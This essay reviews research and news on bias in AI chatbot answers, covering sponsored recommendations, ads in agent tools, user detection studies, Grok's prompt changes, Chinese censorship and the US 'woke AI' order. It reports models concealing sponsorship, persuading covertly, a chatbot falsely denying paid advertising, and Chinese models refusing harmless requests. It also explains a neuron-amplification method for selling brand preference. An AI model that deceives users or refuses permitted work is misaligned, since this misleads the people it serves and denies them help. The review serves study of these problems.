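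Results for the two OpenAI models can be compared directly. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight in 61% of trials, close to the figure of about 70% implied by the original equation. GPT-4o recommended it in 45%, compared with an implied 71%. The paper suggests that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in the meantime, so test results may no longer apply to a model even if its name stays the same.

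The replication first produced some very different numbers, because the original paper had not described every detail of its software. Three choices each moved a result by tens of percentage points:

- The AI model that graded the answers had a limit of 64 tokens. It used them all on its own reasoning and never gave a verdict, so the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7% when it should have been around 65%.
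- Some models put their answers in a part of the output that the software didn't read. The software stored these answers as blank and never graded them.
- The grader could see the tested model's private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt. It treated this as disclosure to the customer, so models appeared to hide sponsorship only 3% of the time. The original paper's figure was about 96%.

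A researcher who made only the token-limit mistake would conclude that models resist sponsors, while one who let the grader see the model's reasoning would conclude that models disclose sponsors. Published rates therefore depend heavily on experimental details that readers rarely see.

The result on payday loans was even more extreme than in the original study. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. But the software counted as a promotion any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the reply warned against it. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because even if none of the 30 was a warning, as many as one in ten of all the replies could have been. Most models would still have promoted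 the loans, but the true rate may be somewhat lower.

Asking for a comparison table nearly eliminates sponsored recommendations, cutting the rate in the open models from 46.9% to 1.0%. One likely reason is that a table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the expensive flight hard to recommend. The request wouldn't help if the site gave the model only sponsored flights, and it would help less if the products differed in ways harder to compare than price.

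### What a test with instructions can show

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions, which is usually desirable. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that a wealthy customer might willingly pay more for a better airline.

The point about price has some merit, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that customers may care about things other than price. But this can't explain most of the results, because the schedules were comparable and the sponsors were chosen at random. Obedience alone can't explain them either. In the loan test, models were instructed to promote lenders only for the user's benefit, so a model could obey by recommending none, as Claude 4.5 Opus almost always did.

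The blog is right that the experiment isn't evidence that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini steers its users towards sponsors. The researchers wrote the instruction themselves, so the results show that many of the models will favour a sponsor when told to, but not that any company tells them to. To find out what a company does, investigators would need its system prompts and contracts, or a test of the finished product. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also replaced the commercial models in the study, so its percentages don't describe their current chatbots.

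The experiment shows that an operator can bias advice with little effort. A travel site can do it by adding one sentence to a system prompt, and the model's training may not prevent this. Rating agencies and investment banks, by contrast, needed many employees to go along with inflated ratings and recommendations, and some of those employees wrote emails that later became evidence.

### Agents that shop for people

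An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for someone, such as comparing products and buying one. In earlier experiments that Pouryousef and colleagues review, agents were less likely to choose an item labelled "Sponsored". Davood Wadi and Yu Ma found in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) that this effect was weaker when the system prompt said the agent worked for a booking platform. This fits the results of Wu and colleagues, whose assistants also worked for a booking site. The same model may therefore give better advice in a customer's own agent than in a shop's.

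A shop can also influence a choice by deciding what its agent asks the customer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with simulated customers and products. The agent chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases when it asked neutral questions, and in 28 when it asked questions that favoured the sponsor. Changing the questions made the choice worse in 12 cases and better in none.

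If a mattress shop's sponsor makes good firm beds, the shop's AI agent could ask how firm a bed the customer likes and never ask whether they get too hot at night. The recommendation would fit the customer's answers and still be wrong for them. An AI judge reviewed 20 conversations with slanted questions and rated all 20 recommendations consistent with the customer's answers, but found that none of the conversations covered the trade-off between the products. A customer who checked only whether the recommendation matched their answers would not notice the problem.

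Merely mentioning the shop's commercial interest didn't change the agent's final choices in this experiment, and the agent still asked about both important features in 39 of 40 cases. Soft pressure may therefore matter less in some settings than Wu and colleagues' results suggest, although 40 simulated cases aren't enough to establish this.

### Ads inside an agent's tools

Agents often get information from outside tools, such as a shop's product search. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. The business that runs a tool can put ads in its results, so a sponsor can reach the agent without paying the chatbot's owner.

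Pouryousef and colleagues looked for such ads in November 2026 and found few. Of 101,363 tool servers that anyone could use, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising. They examined 6,499 ads from the 226 servers that returned ads when queried. Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 65% of the links hid their destination.

The ads also changed with the user's purpose. The tools returned almost the same ads when the researchers repeated a query, but the overlap in ads fell by 40 percentage points when they kept the subject and changed the purpose, for example by asking to buy something. The ads were not labeled any better when the user seemed ready to buy.

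Most of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues could trace to a tool's operator were affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission if the user buys. An operator can add such a link to a product that its tool would have recommended anyway, so the link creates a conflict of interest but doesn't prove bias. Sponsored items that the operator inserts into the results are more worrying, because they can change what the agent sees and in what order. The researchers found only 197 of these, on nine servers. Their figures are minimums because they couldn't examine servers that require a login.

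They also didn't measure what agents told users. A model receives a sponsored label as ordinary text and can leave it out of its answer, as models often did in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose that every tool mark its ads in a standard format, so that the user's software could show the label even if the model left it out.

### Bias without an instruction

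Models can favour a company even when nobody asks them to. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes a test in which coding agents wrote programs that needed to call an AI model. When free to choose, Anthropic's Claude used Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. When the researchers told each agent that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude didn't.

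These preferences could come from training on examples that use the company's own products, even if no one planned to promote them. But they still bring the company business, and the system prompt would contain no instruction that someone could delete to remove them.

Someone could also create such a preference deliberately and sell it. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. A language model contains many small computing units called neurons. The researchers give the model sentences with a missing brand name and calculate which neurons make it more likely to fill in a particular brand, such as Hyatt. They exclude neurons that also make rival hotels more likely, then multiply the activity of the remaining ones by a fixed factor while the model writes. The more neurons they amplify, the more strongly the model tends to recommend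 Hyatt.

Yun and colleagues propose a system in which advertisers would bid for a number of neurons in an AI model, and the platform would set prices to balance its revenue against the quality of the answers. They report that the answers still read naturally, though they measured quality with an AI model, not with customers. Their research proposal shows that a sponsor could buy influence over every sentence of an answer, with no separate ad to label and no written instruction for an employee to leak.

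## Can users tell when an answer has been bent?

A user who suspects a chatbot of favouring a sponsor can't see what it would have written without one. Researchers can choose the sponsors themselves and then ask people what they noticed. In these experiments, most people missed the commercial bias. About half noticed political bias when asked about it, but noticing it didn't seem to protect them from its influence.

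### Choosing a book

The largest test of commercial bias is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro. In early 2026 they ran two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books, and registered their predictions in advance. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive afterwards. The software secretly and randomly designated one in five of the books it displayed as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

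Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that listed the sponsored book first and ran on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b). One of the chatbot's four versions described every book neutrally. The other three were instructed to persuade the participant to choose the sponsored book. Of these, one gave no warning, one came with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and one was instructed to hide the persuasion.

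| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping their book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
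| Persuasive chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | −5.2 points |

Placement alone had little effect. The search page's 22.4% was not significantly above chance, and the neutral chatbot's 26.8% was not significantly above the search page. A likely reason is that participants could read the descriptions and choose by taste, so a book's position in the list mattered little. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 percentage points, with no significant differences between the five models.

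Salvi and colleagues used three other AI models to identify the tactics in each description. The persuasive chatbot used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for unsponsored ones, and linked sponsored books to the participant's tastes 65 points more often. It also made the unsponsored books look worse, giving them caveats or warnings 55 points more often and flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Outright false claims were rare.

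The chatbot's criticism of other books was a better predictor of a participant choosing the sponsored one than its praise was. This is only a correlation, because the chatbot chose its own tactics and may have used more of them on people who were easier to persuade. But it suggests why the bias was hard to see, since an honest bookseller also recommends one book warmly and warns that another is slow. A participant who read such a warning couldn't know that the chatbot might have left it out if that book had been the sponsored one.

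### How many people noticed

Salvi and colleagues measured detection accuracy as the average of participants' scores. They first asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

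With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9% in the table. Most people didn't notice the bias, but those who did usually identified it correctly. On the search page, 11.7% reported bias, but only 24.4% of the books they named were sponsored, which is close to what guessing would produce. It seems that about one person in ten will suspect a system without spotting what it promotes.

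Some users suspect even a neutral chatbot of bias, which helps an owner who wants to hide it. When the chatbot concealed its intent, the share of participants who reported bias was not significantly higher than with the neutral chatbot. It still persuaded many people, although its gain over neutral descriptions was about 60% smaller than that of open persuasion. If such a chatbot had a million users, many thousands would rightly suspect it, but their complaints would look much like those of people who wrongly suspected a neutral one.

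Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the label and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so they don't rule out an effect. The labelled and unlabelled chatbots were also tested in separate experiments a few weeks apart. The 35.1% detection accuracy comes from a survey question about bias, and some participants may have seen the word "Sponsored" without concluding that the chatbot's advice was biased.

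### When participants learned the truth

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let participants choose again.

About 150 of the people who used the persuasive chatbot without a label had kept their book. After learning the truth, 26 of them took the dollar instead, while five people switched from the dollar to the book. The share choosing the book had a net fall of about 5 points for all three persuasive chatbots, including the one with a label and a warning, so participants seem to have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the label. The fall on the search page was small and could have been due to chance.

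Participants decided whether to keep their book before reading it, so their choice shows only how good they expected it to be. Salvi and colleagues go further and take the equal rates of keeping the book as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. Nearly two-thirds of participants had also taken the dollar the first time, so they couldn't show disappointment by giving up a book. Participants' satisfaction didn't indicate bias either, since they rated their overall experience with the persuasive chatbot about as highly as with the neutral one, and higher than with the search page.

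The stakes were low, since nobody was spending their own money and every book came from lists of readers' favourites. People might be more careful when choosing a loan or a washing machine, where a bad recommendation could do more harm. The experiment covered one type of product in one session, so it can't show whether regular customers would learn to recognise the bias or come to trust the chatbot more. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up online, which a real shopper could do in a minute. A real advertiser, however, could promote products that suit the customer, which might make persuasion more effective than it was with random books.

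### Ads inside everyday answers

People often use chatbots for tasks other than shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested ads in tasks such as planning meals and writing a cover letter. They told 179 Americans that the study was about a chatbot's personality. One version of the chatbot had no ads, one worked hidden ads into its replies, and one did the same but put a small "Sponsored" link below each reply that contained an ad. Each version ran on GPT-4o for some participants and on the older GPT-3.5 for others.

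The system inferred each user's interests from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic, and prompted the model to mention it subtly. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get a sensible plan that included a particular calorie-counting app.

The journal version of *Ads That Talk Back* found that about half of the people who received labelled ads missed the label, even though products appeared almost eight times in an average conversation. Of the 58 people, 30 (51.7%) noticed the label, and at most four clicked on it.

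Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% of participants who were shown ads noticed products or brands in the replies, but many didn't think of them as ads. One participant who saw Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned assumed it was "simply because they are popular". That's a reasonable guess, because models trained on web pages tend to name popular brands even when nobody has paid for the mention.

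Participants rated a GPT-4o chatbot with hidden ads as more helpful and credible than the one without ads, apparently in part because they took the advertising links for references. Labelling the ads lowered these ratings, but participants still found the chatbot more helpful and credible than the version without ads. Each group had only about 30 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, a smaller model's answers scored lower in every category if they contained ads.

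GPT-3.5 advertised more clumsily. It struggled when users asked it to stop mentioning products, and one participant described it as "more of a salesperson". People also viewed the products it advertised less favourably. Tang and colleagues conclude that ads become harder to detect as models improve, although results from two old models are weak evidence for a trend.

Once the questionnaire raised the subject of advertising, participants who had just rated the chatbot as credible called ads in its replies manipulative or intrusive. They were judging the same replies, but now knew that someone might be selling to them.

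### Why an ordinary answer gives no warning

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright used the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people learn over their lives about how others try to influence them. This knowledge makes people more sceptical of a remark only if they recognise it as selling. A shopper doubts a salesman who admires the jacket she is trying on because she knows why he might say so, but she would believe the same words from a stranger in the next fitting room.

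Most advertising looks different from what surrounds it, as billboards and television commercials do, which helps people recognize it. A sponsored recommendation in a chatbot's reply has the same typeface and tone as the rest of the answer, and it responds to the user's own question. Users who assume that the chatbot has no stake in the answer have no reason to discount the recommendation.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, placed the same ad at different points in the same answer, with and without a sponsored label, and asked people which version they preferred. Labelling the ad shifted readers' preference towards having it at the end. An ad in the middle of an answer can read smoothly when readers take it for advice, but seem intrusive once they know it is an ad.

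Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether recognizing persuasion also weakens its effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy, and measured their support for it before and after the conversation on a 0-to-100 scale. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent label reading "AI-generated", and a third saw that label together with the chatbot's actual instructions. These included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order not to reveal its goal.

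Support rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 when people could read the chatbot's instructions. The AI label made almost no difference, since 98–99% of participants in every group realised they were talking to an AI. People who read the instructions were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, and they argued back more. The chatbot behaved identically in all three groups, so the difference must come from what people knew about it.

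This may explain why the "Sponsored" label did so little in the book experiment. It showed users which product was promoted, but not that the chatbot would praise it and find fault with the others. The comparison is loose, because one experiment concerned novels and the other public policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also can't tell which part of the instructions mattered most, and the order to conceal the goal may have been what put people off. Even when participants saw all the instructions, their views still moved about half as far as those of the other participants.

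### Biased answers about politics

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The participants did not know that some of the chatbots had instructions to favour liberal positions and some to favour conservative ones, while the rest were neutral.

In one task, participants played a city mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. The figures below are average changes in each area's share of the budget, for people whose chatbot leaned against their party.

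| Area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

In the other task, people used the chatbot to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Both biased chatbots could shift opinions, but less consistently. The liberal one raised support for liberal causes, but no more than the neutral one did.

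When asked directly, 54% of participants with a biased chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. That is far more than in the book experiment, perhaps because people can recognize a conservative argument more easily than a sponsored novel. Yet Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing the bias reduced its influence. The study may have been too small to detect a modest reduction, and people weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

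The researchers measured these effects immediately after short conversations about a set topic, and everyday use may differ. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot subtly and secretly tried to persuade some of its users, with little effect on their political views.

On a five-point scale, though, people with the persuasive chatbot rated it about 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for feeling biased. They trusted it as much as the other users trusted theirs and sent about as many messages, but were slightly less willing to use it in future. These differences are small, and the first two were only just statistically significant. Still, they suggest that a chatbot's owner could lose some users because they vaguely feel pushed, even if few of them could say why.

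### Who notices, and whether knowing about AI helps

People who are used to chatbots can still miss a bent answer. About three-quarters of the participants in the book experiment used an AI assistant at least a few times a week, and 173 of Tang and colleagues' 179 participants had used ChatGPT before. Some of the more experienced ones recognised the advertising immediately because they knew that chatbots didn't normally behave that way. Experience would help less if ads in answers became common.

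Fisher and colleagues found weak evidence that knowing about AI helps people resist its influence. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less influenced on conservative topics, but most other comparisons showed no clear benefit. Participants rated their own knowledge, and people who consider themselves well informed may also be more confident in their political opinions.

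*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) suggests looking for a faint disclosure, a little-known brand, or a sudden change of tone. These signs should help users catch careless advertising, but they would be less useful against a famous brand that had paid for its place, or a chatbot told to be subtle. Asking the chatbot may not work either. When one of Tang and colleagues' participants asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, it said no.

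A warning can help if it is specific. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before a short conversation with ChatGPT meant to change their minds, some read that AI systems can be biased, and others read that ChatGPT leaned against their own political party.

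The general warning made no detectable difference. The strongest version of the partisan warning, which added details about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, reduced the average change in opinion by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4. People who read it wrote more and argued more. They could correct for a bias once they had been told its direction, like the Argentines who added ten points to the official inflation rate.

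But DiGiuseppe and Robison had instructed ChatGPT to stay truthful and argue for the economists' consensus, so the warning made people less likely to accept information that most experts consider correct. They told Democrats that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left, and found no significant difference in how well the two warnings worked. A politician who wants voters to ignore an accurate chatbot could give the same kind of warning.

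## What have owners and governments done to the political content of AI answers?

Researchers wrote the political instructions in those experiments, but companies have also changed what their chatbots tell the public about politics. Elon Musk's company xAI has rewritten the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, after Musk complained about its answers. Chinese law requires companies to restrict political content before they can launch a chatbot. Since 2025, the US government has demanded "ideological neutrality" in the models it buys.

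### Grok's instructions in 2025

Many people use Grok on X, the social network Musk owns, by tagging it in public posts and asking it to settle arguments. Musk calls it "maximally truth-seeking" and promotes it as an alternative to "woke" rivals.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's publicly visible system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Babuschkin said that the employee made the change without asking anyone, that Musk wasn't involved, and that xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. Even if his account is true, one employee could change Grok's answers about the company's owner without approval. Musk was also working for Trump's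 administration at the time, so the instruction protected both the owner and his political ally.

For several hours on 14 May, Grok produced answers about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever users had asked. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't say who. Musk often makes similar claims about violence against white South Africans, but that doesn't show whether he ordered the change, an employee made it to please him, or neither.

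xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It also said that it would stop employees from changing the prompt without review and hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI made the next changes deliberately. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America tends to be deadlier, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In early July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes a programmer who considered these instructions more aggressive than earlier versions.

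Within days, Grok praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness. On 11 July it told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly, and on 15 July, about a week after the withdrawal, it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

Musk has also promised to change individual answers. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning". According to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), the new answer was low fertility rates, which Musk often warns about.

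### What the new prompts did

The New York Times measured the effect of these changes with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The reporters accessed Grok through its programming interface and gave it the system prompts xAI had used at different times, which recreated its earlier behaviour, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

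One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" when given the prompt from 16 May, but with the prompt from 6 July it answered that data linked the left to more violent incidents.

By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).

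xAI could therefore push Grok to the right overall, but not on every subject. A likely reason is that an instruction to be "politically incorrect" doesn't say what to think about abortion or taxes. The model has to work out what the phrase implies for each subject from its training, and the result may not match what the owner wanted.

The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the instructions caused most of the slant, because a slant from training should have appeared in both versions. A company using Grok in its own product may therefore get different political answers than a person would get by asking Grok on X.

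### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, a model that sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. When the programmer Simon Willison and others asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict. Users saw similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok 4 didn't look up his views for a nonpolitical question about the best type of mango.

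In tests by the news agency AFP, Grok referred to Musk on some questions but not on most. When AFP asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok retrieved polls, searched Musk's posts, found none about the election, and then included a warning in its answer that one candidate's policies might conflict with "Elon's vision". When AFP asked whom "one" should support instead, the answer was longer and drew on a wider range of sources.

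The system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions and, because xAI had made it, looked for what the company or Musk had said so that it could align itself with them. xAI added an instruction to answer from independent analysis and said it was also working on a fix to the underlying model.

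This episode shows the limits of publishing system prompts. Publication helped outsiders notice and test the July changes, but the prompt contained no reference to Musk's opinions. Users discovered the searches only because Grok displayed some of its reasoning. If it had learned Musk's positions in training, it could have repeated them without searching.

In 2026 Grok did well in a neutrality test by the company Vetto. An AI model played the user in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, and four other models graded the replies. Grok 4.3 passed on a single attempt 72% of the time, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8, 34% for GPT-5.5 and 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vetto warns that judges, whether human or AI, may have political biases. Benchmarks usually test a model without the instructions its owner adds to the public version. If Vetto did the same, the result fits what the Times found for the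 business version and is little evidence of how Grok answers people on X.

### China's rules for AI services

xAI chose what to change in Grok, and other American companies were free to do otherwise. In China, the government requires every company that offers a chatbot to the public to restrict its political content. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), describe how the rules work and test what Chinese models do with political questions.

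China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. The CAC counted 238 services that completed this process in 2024.

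Companies must also ensure that their training data is lawful, filter out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. The CAC then checks the models' answers. In a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, officials reported that one company had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had improved their software for blocking sensitive content. The government can therefore influence both a model's training and the filters around it.

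Officials can censor AI answers without listing every forbidden one. They can leave companies to decide what to block and punish them for mistakes, as China already does with social media. This encourages companies to block too much. Suppose one offending answer costs a company as much as 1,000 ordinary answers earn. The company then makes more money by refusing any question with more than about a one-in-1,000 chance of producing an offending answer, even though nearly all the answers it withholds would have been acceptable. Pan and Xu found a possible example when they asked the Chinese model DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall. DeepSeek refused, perhaps because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

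### How Chinese models answered

Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports on China, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually, and events that it had censored on social media. They asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations. The table gives the share of questions in Chinese that the models refused to answer.

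| Model | Year tested | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models, including GPT-4o | 2023 and 2025 | 0–2.8% |

The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American range.

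One Chinese model avoided a question about internet censorship by answering that the government manages the internet according to law, without mentioning the system that blocks foreign websites. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. That error could have come from censorship or from a lack of training data about him. Either way, someone who had never heard of Liu would not know that anything was missing.

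Pan and Xu considered other explanations for the gap. Chinese models may learn from text that is already heavily censored, in which case they should do much better in English. All the models refused somewhat less often in English, but the difference was smaller than that between Chinese and American models. Chinese models might also have been less capable, or their developers might have been serving different customers. But the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which is hard to explain by a general lack of ability.

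The timing also fits the theory that regulation contributed to the refusals, since ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the rules took effect. But ChatGLM is a single model with academic origins, and its developers may have had other reasons to let it answer. Pan and Xu warn that their study compares models at particular times and doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals. Censored text and state media in the training data probably explain some of the difference.

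The percentages also don't describe the Chinese chatbots people use now. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023 and the fourth from early 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Even for that period, the percentages may understate the restrictions ordinary users faced, because Pan and Xu sent most questions through programming interfaces. When they tried the public version of Ernie Bot by hand, some questions made it suggest a new topic and erase the whole conversation.

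### The American order against "woke AI"

The US government has set political conditions on the language models it buys, though it doesn't require companies to register chatbots before launch. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It instructs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles.

The principle of "truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires that they not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can therefore keep a political slant if it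 discloses it.

If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the White House budget office, which issued this memo, M-26-04, on 11 December 2025. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

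- its policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary of the model, system or data, with information such as known risks and test results
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts, training details that affect accuracy, the kinds of answers that filters block, and the results of tests for political bias. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where they can.

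The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, then spent months writing a standard contract clause. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a revised draft that required contractors to ensure that models were "developed and monitored" according to the principles. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final version took effect on 19 October 2026 with some changes industry groups had asked for. The next day, the Pentagon sent its buyers its own template language and told them compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

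### Removing bias or rewarding obedience

The administration argues that companies had already put politics into their models and that taxpayers shouldn't pay for the result. Its clearest example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in pictures. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 over errors like these. The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, so in principle a company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it.

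Some evidence also points to a political lean in AI answers. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of American news coverage, describes a Washington Post analysis of answers on about 29 sensitive issues. GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a left-leaning view 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only a right-leaning view. Whether a left-leaning answer is biased depends on the question and the evidence, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

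Vice President JD Vance repeated the accusation on 1 December 2026, claiming that the creators of nearly every major model build their politics into its answers (webindia123, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*, 2026). Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, objects that Vance allowed a possible exception for Musk, the owner with the best-documented record of doing this.

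Critics of the order worry that companies will try to please the administration instead of making their models more accurate. When Trump signed it, Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official under President Biden, told the Associated Press that using contracts as leverage was softer than China's approach but still coercive, and would push companies to censor themselves. The order names only one dogma, DEI, and its definition includes concepts like "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A developer that wants to keep its contracts could reasonably conclude that officials will look harder for left-wing answers than for right-wing ones, which would give it a reason to make its models lean right.

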